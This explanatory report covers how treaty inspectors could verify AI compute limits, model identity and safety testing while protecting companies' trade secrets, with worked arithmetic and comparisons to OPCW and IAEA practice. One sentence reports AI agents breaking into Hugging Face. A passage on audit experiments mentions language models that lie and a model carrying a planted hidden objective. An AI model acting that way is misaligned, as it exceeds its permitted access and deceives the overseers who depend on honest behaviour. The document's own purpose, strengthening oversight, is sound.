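# Protecting AI companies' trade secrets during international treaty inspections

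## Treaty inspections of AI companies and the secrets at stake

In a treaty inspection, people or instruments trusted by several states check whether one of those states is keeping its promises. Inspectors have checked nuclear material and chemicals this way for decades, and since about 2023 a small group of researchers has worked on how they might do the same for advanced artificial intelligence. If states adopt such checks, inspectors will spend much of their time on private property, close to things that companies guard: model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who copies them run the model), training data, the methods behind a model, and customers' records. A company that expects to lose these to a competitor will fight the treaty, and a government that expects the same has a reason not to sign.

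### Why a treaty between states would reach private firms

Private firms own most of what an AI treaty between governments would regulate. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, as the first technology of such importance that government neither developed nor incubated. Only a few companies have the computing power and proprietary tools to build these models, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board. A single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The board considers this concentration an advantage because verification needs the cooperation of only a few parties. But those parties compete with one another, so an inspector who visits all of them will know something about each one's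 competitors.

A treaty would reach the firms through their governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the party proving its compliance may be a government, which can bind the companies on its territory as part of the agreement. The government would make the commitment and answer for any breach, while developers (companies that train advanced models) or cloud providers (companies that own data centres and rent out computing) would give inspectors access to their buildings and logs.

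Inspectors could sometimes verify older arms control treaties from outside a factory. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) recalls that under the Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah. Missiles are large and have to leave by road or rail, but an AI model can be sent over a cable or never leave the building. The same chips can also train a medical model one month and a cyberweapon the next. An inspector at the gate would learn little more than that the building uses a lot of power.

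### What the proposals would have inspectors do

Most proposals begin with a declaration. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a scheme in which a developer notifies its own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider confirms the notification before providing the chips. Baker and colleagues divide the checking that follows into two jobs. Inspectors have to establish that declared work matches its declaration, meaning that the model came from the stated data and code and has the properties the rules require. They also have to establish that nobody did large-scale work without declaring it, whether in a known data centre with unexplained computing time or in a hidden one. Both checks have to work, because a cheat would exploit the weaker one.

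Treaty inspections would involve visits to data centres, tests of models and interviews with staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose relying mainly on continuous remote monitoring, using power-grid data, records of chip exports and patterns of cloud use. Inspectors would visit a site after an anomaly or at a member state's request, and would also visit the largest facilities routinely.

The rules could be mild, such as a duty to test a model before its wide release, or severe. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, want the United States and China to lead a group of states that caps the size of training runs and forbids some research (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). How much a company exposes depends partly on how severe the rule is. An inspector can confirm that a test took place without learning how the developer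 built the model, but it is hard to see how anyone could police a ban on certain research without knowing what the researchers are working on.

Baker and colleagues sort the available tools into six layers, each of which could check compliance without the others if states built it in full. Security features inside AI chips would log what the chips do, for confidential analysis. Network taps outside the chips would intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work. Analog sensors such as power meters would help estimate how much computing a building did in total, while a separate trusted cluster reran parts of the declared work to check the declaration. The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with personnel, and the work of national intelligence agencies. States could start on these with little preparation, though nobody knows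 how well they would perform against a government whose insiders are few, loyal and good at lying. The hardware layers could give firmer answers, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until engineers make substantial progress. All six layers apply to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, and they may miss anything smaller.

No AI treaty with inspections exists as of December 2026, and opinions differ on how soon one could work. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that serious effort could make checks on data centres possible within a few years. One scheme they describe needs purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that can run computations without exposing the inputs. For mechanisms built into chips, the UN Scientific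 Advisory Board reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, dated 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, describe mechanisms of varying maturity and call for more research, testing and contact with industry before anyone settles on an arrangement.

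### US-China talks in late 2026

A treaty without the United States and China would leave out the two leading AI powers. Their governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the administration changed in Washington, as Asia Society recounts, and the two governments did not return to the subject until the Beijing summit of May 2026.

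In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what sort of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would then tell the other. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*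 (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, the Russian agency RIA Novosti reported Trump's statement that the two had agreed to work out joint safety measures, in *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same article describes new American restrictions, issued that week, on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The presidents were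 due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of these reported commitments provides for inspections. The closest is the exchange of testing practices, which doesn't require access to another party's facilities. Asia Society expects the next year or two to bring channels between experts and some narrow confidence-building measures, and considers a single arms-control treaty unlikely. One reason is that in both countries, the agencies with authority tend not to be the ones that know how to test models. This matters to companies because a government with too few people who can evaluate a model will also have too few who can tell which company records an inspector really needs.

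### Two existing inspectorates

Designers of an AI inspectorate borrow mostly from two bodies, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The OPCW, based in The Hague, carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has been in force since 1997. The CWC bans chemical weapons and subjects private chemical plants as well as military sites to inspection. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors and works under detailed confidentiality rules. The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count about 3,000 IAEA verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

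### A fictional case

Take an invented example, simple enough to calculate with. A developer rents 50,000 AI chips for 100 days, or 2,400 hours, in a building where a cloud provider runs 100,000. Other customers use the rest. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second at its peak. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so the run achieves only 40% of the peak, a share that engineers call utilisation. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, and the whole run therefore takes

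50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 operations.

The finished model has 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and uses all of them to process each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Many real models use only a fraction of their parameters per token, which would complicate the arithmetic.

The developer's country has joined a treaty that requires developers to declare runs of this size and let the inspecting body see the model tested. The inspecting body is the international organisation or group of states that checks compliance. Its inspectors want to know whether the 50,000 chips did the declared work, how the model performs on the test, and whether the other 50,000 chips were running an undeclared part of the same project. The records that could settle the last point belong to the provider and its other customers, who have trained no declared model.

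### What makes information a trade secret

The developer would have to publish an invention to patent it, so it relies on trade secret law for much of what it knows. The international standard is Article 39 of the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property. Its second paragraph, as reproduced by Taiwan's intellectual property office, allows people and companies to prevent others from acquiring, disclosing or using their information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices." To qualify, the information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps under the circumstances to keep it secret.

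"Secret" is defined fairly loosely here, as information that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know and cannot readily get. The article also covers the precise way someone has combined known components. A training recipe may well consist of published techniques, but the developer's selection of techniques and the proportions it used can still be its trade secret.

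United States law is similar. The federal definition, which Congress last revised in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, requires the owner to have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

An inspection makes the "reasonable steps" condition harder to meet. Owners may share trade secrets, and routinely do, with employees, suppliers and auditors whose contracts forbid them to pass anything on. But an owner who shows a secret to someone with no duty to keep it can lose legal protection against everyone. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that a company had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency, the US Supreme Court said that such a disclosure extinguishes the owner's property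 right. It also held that where a statute had promised the company confidentiality, the government's later disclosure of the data could be a taking of property, which the Constitution forbids without compensation.

Inspectors have to be under a duty of confidence before they see anything. If a developer's engineers explained their data mixture to an inspector who was not bound to secrecy by the treaty, national law or a signed undertaking, a competitor that later obtained the mixture could argue in court that the developer had given its secret away. The developer could reply that the test is what was reasonable under the circumstances and that the law required it to admit the inspector. That is a decent argument, but relying on it would be unwise. TRIPS offers little help, because its separate paragraph on data submitted to governments covers only test data for new medicines and agricultural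 chemicals. An AI treaty would have to create the duty of confidence itself or require its members to create it.

### Who might receive a leak, and how

Baker and colleagues define a leak as any unauthorised access, whether or not the information becomes public. Narrow access solely to check agreed rules counts as authorised. Under this definition, an inspector who describes the data mixture to a friend at another company has leaked it, even if the friend tells no one else.

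The damage from a leak depends on who receives the secret. A rival firm gains most from methods, which can spare it months of failed experiments. The law also works best against a rival firm, since it has assets and customers, and a court can order it to stop using the secret and pay damages. A rival state may prefer the weights. It can run them for military or intelligence work without selling a product, and a foreign court's order is unlikely to stop it. It may also pass methods to its own companies, whose products then compete with the owner's and show no visible link to the inspection. If the secret reaches the public, the owner loses both its commercial lead and its legal protection, because information that everyone in the trade knows is no longer a trade secret. If the weights become public, anyone with enough chips can also run the model and train away its safeguards.

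In Baker and colleagues' reading of the history, past negotiators worried mainly about leaks that endangered national security and less about trade secrets. Those two concerns are hard to separate for the weights of a frontier model.

A dishonest inspector could copy a file or remember a number, then sell it or take it to a new employer. The temptation would be larger than in older inspection regimes because a developer's competitors would like to hire anyone competent to inspect it, and at much higher pay. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million.

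Hackers could also break into the inspecting body, even if every inspector behaves properly. If the body visits all the leading developers and keeps what it collects, a spy could steal several companies' secrets from one place. Its security would have to match that of the best-defended company, which may be difficult for an international body with dozens of member states and a modest budget.

The remaining route is inference from published findings, which requires no wrongdoing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that basic facts, such as a data centre's location or computing capacity, could reveal other sensitive information. In the fictional case, suppose the inspecting body publishes three numbers to show that the declaration was accurate: 50,000 chips, 100 days and 1.7 × 10^26 operations. A competitor looks up the chip's advertised peak speed and calculates that the same chips running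 at that speed for 100 days would have performed 4.3 × 10^26 operations. It divides the published total by this figure to get the developer's utilisation, 40%. If the competitor has been getting 30% from the same chips, it now knows that a better result is possible and that matching it would cut the chip time for a run of this size by a quarter. To prevent this, the inspecting body would have had to withhold one of the three numbers or round it heavily. Neither a confidentiality agreement with the inspectors nor better computer security would have been enough.

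## Deciding which secrets inspectors must see

In the fictional case, the developer's utilisation figure became public because the inspecting body published more than anyone needed to know. Inspectors can make the same mistake earlier by collecting more evidence than they need. Secrecy undertakings and secure computers can fail to protect what an inspector has seen, but a secret that no inspector sees doesn't depend on them. It therefore makes sense to work out what each treaty rule requires someone to see before arguing over who should see it.

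### From a rule to the evidence for it

Negotiators can start by rewriting a treaty rule as a yes-or-no question. Engineers then list all the evidence that could answer it, and the parties choose the convincing item that reveals the least.

How much a developer must reveal depends heavily on how the inspectors' question is worded. Inspectors who ask "How large was the training run?" are likely to request the developer's full records, while those who ask "Did the run stay below the limit?" may need very little. The 50,000 chips in the fictional case could have performed at most 4.3 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, even if they had never paused. If the treaty's limit is 5 × 10^26, an inspector who has confirmed which chips the run used, and for how long, can answer yes without learning the utilisation, which is the share of peak performance the chips achieved. If the limit is 2 × 10^26, that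 evidence is not enough. The run complied only because utilisation was below 46%, and the developer has to prove that. A company that works close to a limit will therefore have to reveal more than one that stays well below it.

A yes-or-no answer also reveals little information. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer can safely let a verifier run secret tests on its model if the only output is "pass" or "fail", since the verifier can then extract almost nothing else. This protects weights very well but methods less well, because an inspector who can choose the questions freely can use each answer to narrow the next question. For example, the inspector could ask whether more than half of the training data is computer code and, if not, whether more than a quarter is. Ten such answers would fix the share to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The parties therefore need to agree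 on the questions before the visit, as well as on the form of the answers.

Limiting investigators to a fixed list of questions keeps them away from unrelated secrets, but also from relevant information that nobody thought to ask about. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed beforehand, and could not query the main model involved. A treaty would need some way to add questions when the evidence raises new ones.

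It is also hard to know in advance which evidence will be convincing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) divides deeper access into "white-box", meaning a model's weights, architecture and internal activity, and "outside-the-box", which includes training data, source code, logs and company documents. Outside assessors often get neither and can only send a model questions and read its replies.

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much the deeper access adds. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of questions it could ask and how much of a model's internal activity it could see. Extra questions and a larger auditor helped more than access to the model's internals in estimating whether the model treated two groups of people differently. Access to the internals was decisive in catching a developer passing off the model's response to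 one input as its response to another. In a third task, detecting lies told by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, the auditor needed to see one internal layer, and further layers added little.

The first two tasks used small classifiers trained for the purpose, so nobody should expect the same trade-offs in a frontier model. But the experiments suggest that a developer that refuses to open its model could bargain by offering many more test queries and more computing time instead. This could work for some questions, but no number of queries can answer the others.

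### Five claims an inspector might check

The number of chips at a site is the easiest claim to check without exposing trade secrets. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates inspections of data centres from inspections of developers. Inspecting a developer may involve interviews, audits of documents and reviews of code, but counting chips needs only a visit to the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Chips could instead report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places. This might reveal only a chip's general area, but anyone who extracted its secret key could fake its position.

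Baker and colleagues consider declarations of who owns which chips much less sensitive than declarations of what the chips do. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A data centre's cabling does deserve some care, because the way a developer wires its chips together affects their utilisation. An inspector who has come to count chips has no reason to photograph the cabling.

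To check the size of a training run, an inspector needs to know how many chips it used, for how long, and how hard they ran. The cloud provider's logs can supply the first two figures. Power meters offer a rough check on the third, though Wasil and colleagues warn that converting energy into operations may be accurate enough only to catch large violations. If doubt remains, the next option is to rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training on a trusted cluster. This exposes far more, because the cluster needs the code, the training data for each stretch, and saved copies of the weights. It would be sensible for a treaty to allow this only if the logs and power readings don't settle the question.

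The claim that nobody did an undeclared run is harder, since one hidden run would refute it and no single record can prove it. Harack and colleagues list this uneven burden of proof among the main difficulties of verification. In practice inspectors have to account for nearly all of the computing time on the site. In the fictional case, the other 50,000 chips were available for 120 million chip-hours. Suppose the treaty forbids undeclared runs of more than 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation a chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a forbidden run would need

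10^25 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours,

or about 6% of the time available. The inspectors would have to explain the other 94% before they could rule out a violation. Most of the logs that would help them concern other customers, who have their own claim to privacy.

Scher and Thiergart favour a physical method that would make many of those logs unnecessary. A provider could arrange chips in groups of 128, for example, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry the text that a finished model produces, but not the much larger streams of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading any code. Even if one group spent the whole 100 days on a secret run, it would complete about 4.4 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of the forbidden amount. But honest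 customers couldn't use those chips for large training jobs either, so the method suits only chips that run finished models.

Inspectors could also recognise ordinary work by its power use and network traffic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 *Summary* of the same research suggests that they could study sample jobs for a limited time, learn what innocent use looks like, and then rely on measurements from outside the chips. It also acknowledges that a determined cheat might imitate that pattern. Interviews are a useful supplement, because an engineer who truthfully answers no to "Do you know of a large run that is missing from this list?" reveals nothing of commercial value.

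The fourth claim is that the model the inspectors tested is the one the public uses. A developer could otherwise submit a weaker or better-behaved model for testing. Inspectors can compare the two models without reading the weights. A program can compute a hash, a short number usually 32 bytes long, from the whole file of weights. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash. If the hash taken during the test matches the hash of the weights on the servers that answer customers, the model is the same.

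Inspectors must still be sure that the hash comes from the file the servers load. This is one reason for the interest in confidential computing, which runs programs in hardware that even its operator cannot look into. Developers also tend to compress a model before they deploy it, or adjust it afterwards, and every change alters the hash. The simplest remedy is to test the compressed version. If the treaty requires a test before compression, inspectors may have to watch a trusted machine repeat the compression, and that machine would need some of the developer's code.

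Sending the same questions to both models would expose less than either method, but it would also provide weaker evidence, because a cheat might recognise the inspectors' questions and route them to the approved model. The result from Goyal and colleagues on swapped responses is a reason not to rely on replies alone, although it comes from small classifiers.

The fifth claim is that the developer carried out the required safety tests and that the model passed. Dated records can show that the tests took place, and inspectors can repeat some of them by querying the model. Even this access reveals a little information. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract pieces of its training data and train imitations on its answers. A fixed set of test questions allows much less of this than an unlimited account does.

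Inspectors need far more access if they suspect that a model is hiding something. In an earlier experiment that Goyal and colleagues describe, a team with a model's weights and training data discovered an objective that researchers had planted in the model, while a team that could only query it did not. A treaty that requires a search for hidden objectives will therefore put more of a company's secrets at risk than one that requires a fixed examination.

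Inspectors also have secrets to protect. Tests of whether a model could help someone make biological or nuclear weapons may contain information that governments guard (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). The state that wrote such a test may not want the developer or another state's inspectors to read it.

Taken together, the five claims call for this evidence:

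| Claim | Weights | Code | Training data | Logs | Staff interviews | Physical measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total chips at a site | No | No | No | Delivery records | Optional | Yes: chip counts, cameras |
| Size of a training run | Only to repeat parts of the run | Only to repeat parts of the run | Only to repeat parts of the run | Yes: chips and hours used | Optional | Yes: power use |
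| No undeclared run | Only to repeat sampled jobs | Only to repeat or classify sampled jobs | Only to repeat sampled jobs | Yes, for nearly all chips | Yes | Yes: power use, network connections |
| Tested model is the deployed model | Hash only | Only if the developer changed the model after the test | No | Yes: which model ran on which servers | Optional | No |
| Safety tests done and passed | Only to search for hidden behaviour | No | Only to search for hidden behaviour | Yes: test records | Yes | No |

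None of the claims requires a person to remove the weights or even look at them. Baker and colleagues would still have developers declare their weights, data and code, on the condition that only protected machines process them. They ask for this much because their scheme is meant to work for almost any rule about models, data or code, including rules not yet written. A treaty with a few fixed rules could require developers to declare less.

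Much of the low-exposure equipment doesn't exist in a form that rival states would trust. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that no AI verification technology was mature and that, even on optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on it. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspection, can often substitute for missing technology. That is encouraging for states that want a treaty soon, but companies would probably have to show human inspectors more under an early treaty than under a later one.

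### How each secret would leak

How someone could steal a secret depends largely on its size. If each of the fictional model's 2 trillion parameters takes up one byte, the weights fill 2 terabytes. The training text would fill tens of terabytes, but the training code might take up only tens of megabytes, which would fit easily on a memory stick.

A training recipe can be far smaller than the weights. The learning rates, data proportions, order of training stages and reasons for each choice might fit into 50 kilobytes, or roughly 8,000 words, while the weights are 40 million times larger. A person could memorise a recipe of that length, since actors who play Hamlet memorise more. A competitor's engineer wouldn't need it word for word, and could benefit from just twenty numbers and an explanation of why the previous attempt failed.

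Suppose the data centre allows inspectors only one outgoing line, limited to 10 kilobits per second. Sending the weights over it would take about 51 years, but the recipe would take 40 seconds. Searches at the door have the same weakness, since guards can find a disk but cannot detect what a visitor remembers. Measures against bulk copying therefore protect the weights and the full training data, but give code only some protection and methods almost none.

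Methods therefore need different protection. Either the inspector never sees them, or someone has to control what the inspector does afterwards. Companies seem to agree. Anthropic and OpenAI fear that outside evaluators working in their offices could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). One measure under discussion would stop an evaluator from working inside two companies at the same time.

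Headline figures, such as the size of a training run, are the hardest to keep secret. They take up only a few bytes, and a treaty may require the developer to hand them over or even publish them. A competitor can then calculate the rest without a source inside the company.

### What the declared numbers give away

Section after section of a draft treaty could ask for two harmless-looking numbers: the operations used in training and the number of parameters. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, engineers relate them with a simple approximation:

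operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model makes a prediction, it does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work, or four more operations.

The fictional developer declares 1.7 × 10^26 operations and 2 trillion parameters. A competitor rearranges the formula:

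tokens ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 ÷ (6 × 2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.4 × 10^13.

The developer trained on about 14 trillion tokens, a figure that it never declared.

The competitor can also compare the developer's ratio of tokens to parameters with published research. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, estimated that a developer with a fixed amount of computing should train on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. With 1.7 × 10^26 operations, that would mean about 1.2 trillion parameters and 24 trillion tokens. The fictional developer used only 7 tokens per parameter. Perhaps it ran short of good text or found a way to learn more from each token. The competitor can't tell which, but it now knows that a lower ratio may be worth testing.

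The inference is weaker for a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few specialised parts of the network. The formula then uses the number of active parameters instead of the total. If the fictional model used 500 billion of its 2 trillion parameters per token, the same number of operations would mean 57 trillion tokens; if it used 200 billion, it would mean 142 trillion. A competitor who knows only the total learns little beyond a minimum of 14 trillion tokens. This protection disappears if the treaty also requires developers to disclose the number of active parameters, and a competitor might estimate that number anyway from the speed and price of the public service.

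Other features of modern training also make the result less precise. The formula counts a passage twice if the developer trains on it twice. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on tasks and receives rewards for success, so part of the computing goes into generating its attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token rather than six. A single total for the whole run helps the developer by hiding how much computing each activity used. A declaration that split the total by training stage would let the competitor separate them.

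Rounding doesn't help much. If the developer declared 2 × 10^26 operations, the competitor's estimate would move only from 14 to 17 trillion tokens. The developer would do better to declare only that the run exceeded a threshold of 10^26 operations, if the rule requires no more than that. The competitor could then infer a minimum of about 8 trillion tokens but no maximum. Inspectors who need the exact figure can see it without publishing it.

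### How much is secret in the first place

Protecting secrets matters less if competitors already know most of them. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, recommends that companies publish much more about how AI progresses, including how capabilities improve with computing and data, how much different techniques contribute, and how best to divide computing among the stages of training. The institute believes that most or all frontier companies in the United States and China probably understand such industry-level metrics well already, so publication is unlikely to change the balance between them.

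Companies used to be more open, which lends some support to the institute's position. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020, and Google published detailed results on scaling in 2022. The institute makes an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs, especially those that companies outside the United States haven't matched.

Developers treat far more than the latest breakthroughs as sensitive. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method out of its March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. The institute itself says that companies disclose most of the information it wants only in a limited way or not at all.

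The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a fact about one company can be much more valuable to competitors than a fact about the whole industry. If every leading firm knows that good engineers get between 30% and 45% utilisation from a certain chip, publishing that range harms nobody. But a firm stuck at 30% would still benefit from learning that a particular rival gets 40% on a particular design. For company-level information about the automation of AI research, the institute argues instead that the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity. That may be right, but the institute concedes that the information is sensitive, and it doesn't want the law to force disclosure. Treaty inspectors would mostly handle company-level information, so the claim that everyone already knows the metrics helps them only modestly.

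The claim is also a judgement about the leading firms. A weaker company, or a government with a weaker AI programme, would learn more from the same figures. This gives states a separate reason for caution. Bucknall and colleagues observe that a leading country may refuse to cooperate with a rival, even on safety, if the rival would gain more capability from the exchange.

However, a company's silence is poor evidence that its information is valuable, because the company loses very little by withholding it and cannot easily find out what its rivals know. An inspecting body could apply a test like the one in trade secret law and ask what a competitor would do differently after learning each item. The fictional developer has a good answer for its utilisation, but would struggle to answer for the number of chips in a building if its supplier had already announced the order.

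### When the secret is the evidence of risk

Choosing the least revealing evidence works only if more than one kind of evidence would be enough. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the AI companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

Some of the information that inspectors may want is also a trade secret. To judge whether a model has learned dangerous biology, an assessor may want to know which papers the developer removed from the training data and which it kept. The filtering rules that determine this are also part of the developer's recipe for training the model. The same conflict arises with AI that helps to develop its successors. The Institute for Progress wants to know how much research each company delegates to AI, how fast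 its models are improving and what drives the improvement. This information would help a government notice a dangerous acceleration, but it would also show a competitor where the company is ahead and why.

With older technologies, it was sometimes easier to share safety information without revealing secrets. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recall, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Safety methods can be harder to separate from trade secrets in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, is a safety technique that also improves the model's performance. An inspector who learns how a company does it well therefore also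 learns something about how to make a better product.

The overlap between what inspectors need to see and what developers need to keep secret is worst for a rule that bans a method, like the research limits that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed. Even if a developer hasn't used the banned method, someone has to look through all its permitted techniques to confirm that.

Negotiators could avoid some of these cases by writing the rule differently. Instead of banning a technique, they could limit the size of training runs or forbid the release of models that score above a certain level on a test. Inspectors could then rely on chip counts, logs and test results. But these rules would be less closely tied to the danger. Baker and colleagues warn that limits on operations or test scores may not fully capture a goal such as preventing harmful capabilities. A developer with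 a much more efficient method could stay under a compute limit and still build the system that the treaty was meant to prevent. If states cannot accept that gap, some person or machine will have to examine the methods themselves.

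## Choosing between international inspectors and a national authority

A developer that has to show its methods to an inspector will care who employs the inspector. An inspector from an international body may be a citizen of a rival state, or may later take a job with a foreign competitor. Both are less likely with an official of the developer's own government, but a rival government has little reason to believe that official's report. The way treaty members divide the work between the international body and the national authority, the government office that carries out a treaty at home, therefore affects both the protection of trade secrets and the credibility of the findings.

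### Four arrangements

In direct international inspection, the inspecting body chooses a site and sends its own staff. They walk through the data centre, read the logs and question the engineers. The national authority issues visas to the inspectors and makes sure the company lets them in. Raw data ends up in the inspectors' notes and, unless the treaty forbids it, on computers at the body's headquarters abroad.

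In an escorted inspection, the same international inspectors enter, but officials of the national authority stay with them. The authority may also collect documents from the company, hand them to the inspectors, and sit in on interviews. The inspectors still see raw data, except what the rules of the visit let an escort withhold. They take home their findings and any copies the treaty allows.

Audited national inspection keeps foreigners out of the building most of the time. The national authority's inspectors read the logs, write a report and keep their working papers. The international body audits the authority by reading the report, questioning the inspectors who wrote it and repeating a few of their checks.

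With parallel national checks, each government inspects its own companies by its own methods. It tells the other governments only the result, for example that every declared model passed its tests, so no foreign official sees the companies' logs.

| Arrangement | Who enters | Who sees raw data | What crosses the border | What a rival state must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct international inspection | International inspectors | International inspectors | Findings, notes, permitted copies | Very little at the sites visited |
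| Escorted inspection | International inspectors and national officials | Both | Findings, permitted copies | That the officials handed over complete records |
| Audited national inspection | National inspectors, occasionally international auditors | National inspectors; auditors see samples | The national report and the auditors' conclusions | Whatever the auditors did not recheck |
| Parallel national checks | National inspectors | National inspectors | Results only | Everything |

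The less a company shows to foreign inspectors, the more a rival state has to rely on the national authority's word. The rival could doubt the authority's honesty, since reporting that the country's leading AI company had cheated would mean reporting its own government's breach of the treaty. It could also doubt the authority's competence. The EU, the United States and China already have bodies that audit AI safety, and developers there report on their own systems, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that such self-reporting doesn't replace external oversight.

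Neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, has a national office ready to carry out these inspections. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has most of the government's expertise in testing models. But Asia Society points out that companies deal with CAISI voluntarily and it cannot block a model's release. In June 2026, officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. China also lacks an evaluator of frontier AI with clear authority. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to enforce even national law consistently. It describes true independence as unrealistic there, but competence and transparency as achievable. Its example is civil nuclear power, where IAEA inspectors work alongside two Chinese bodies, both part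 of Party-led ministries.

### Chemical and nuclear plants

The CWC uses escorted inspection, and national governments do much of the work before an inspector arrives. *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) describes how members obtain the facts that they must declare to the OPCW. Most authorise an agency to demand records from private firms. Canada, South Africa and the United Kingdom gave this job to the national authority, while Japan, Korea and New Zealand chose other agencies. One reason to choose another agency is that the national authority may have little experience of working with industry. Japan and Australia also use permits, which a plant can keep only if it delivers its records in the required form. An AI treaty could copy this by making a permit to run a large data centre conditional on keeping logs.

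The responsible agency then combines the companies' reports into a national declaration. Adding up figures hides individual companies well if there are hundreds of them, but it would hardly work for frontier AI. If a country had two developers and declared only their combined computing, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

When OPCW inspectors visit a plant, the host state may send escorts, but the inspectors examine the site themselves, so other members don't have to take the host's word for what is there. This system has operated since 1997 among states that often distrust one another. Chemical inspectors have an easier task than AI inspectors would in one respect, because they can often establish that a plant isn't making a nerve agent without learning exactly how it makes its pesticide.

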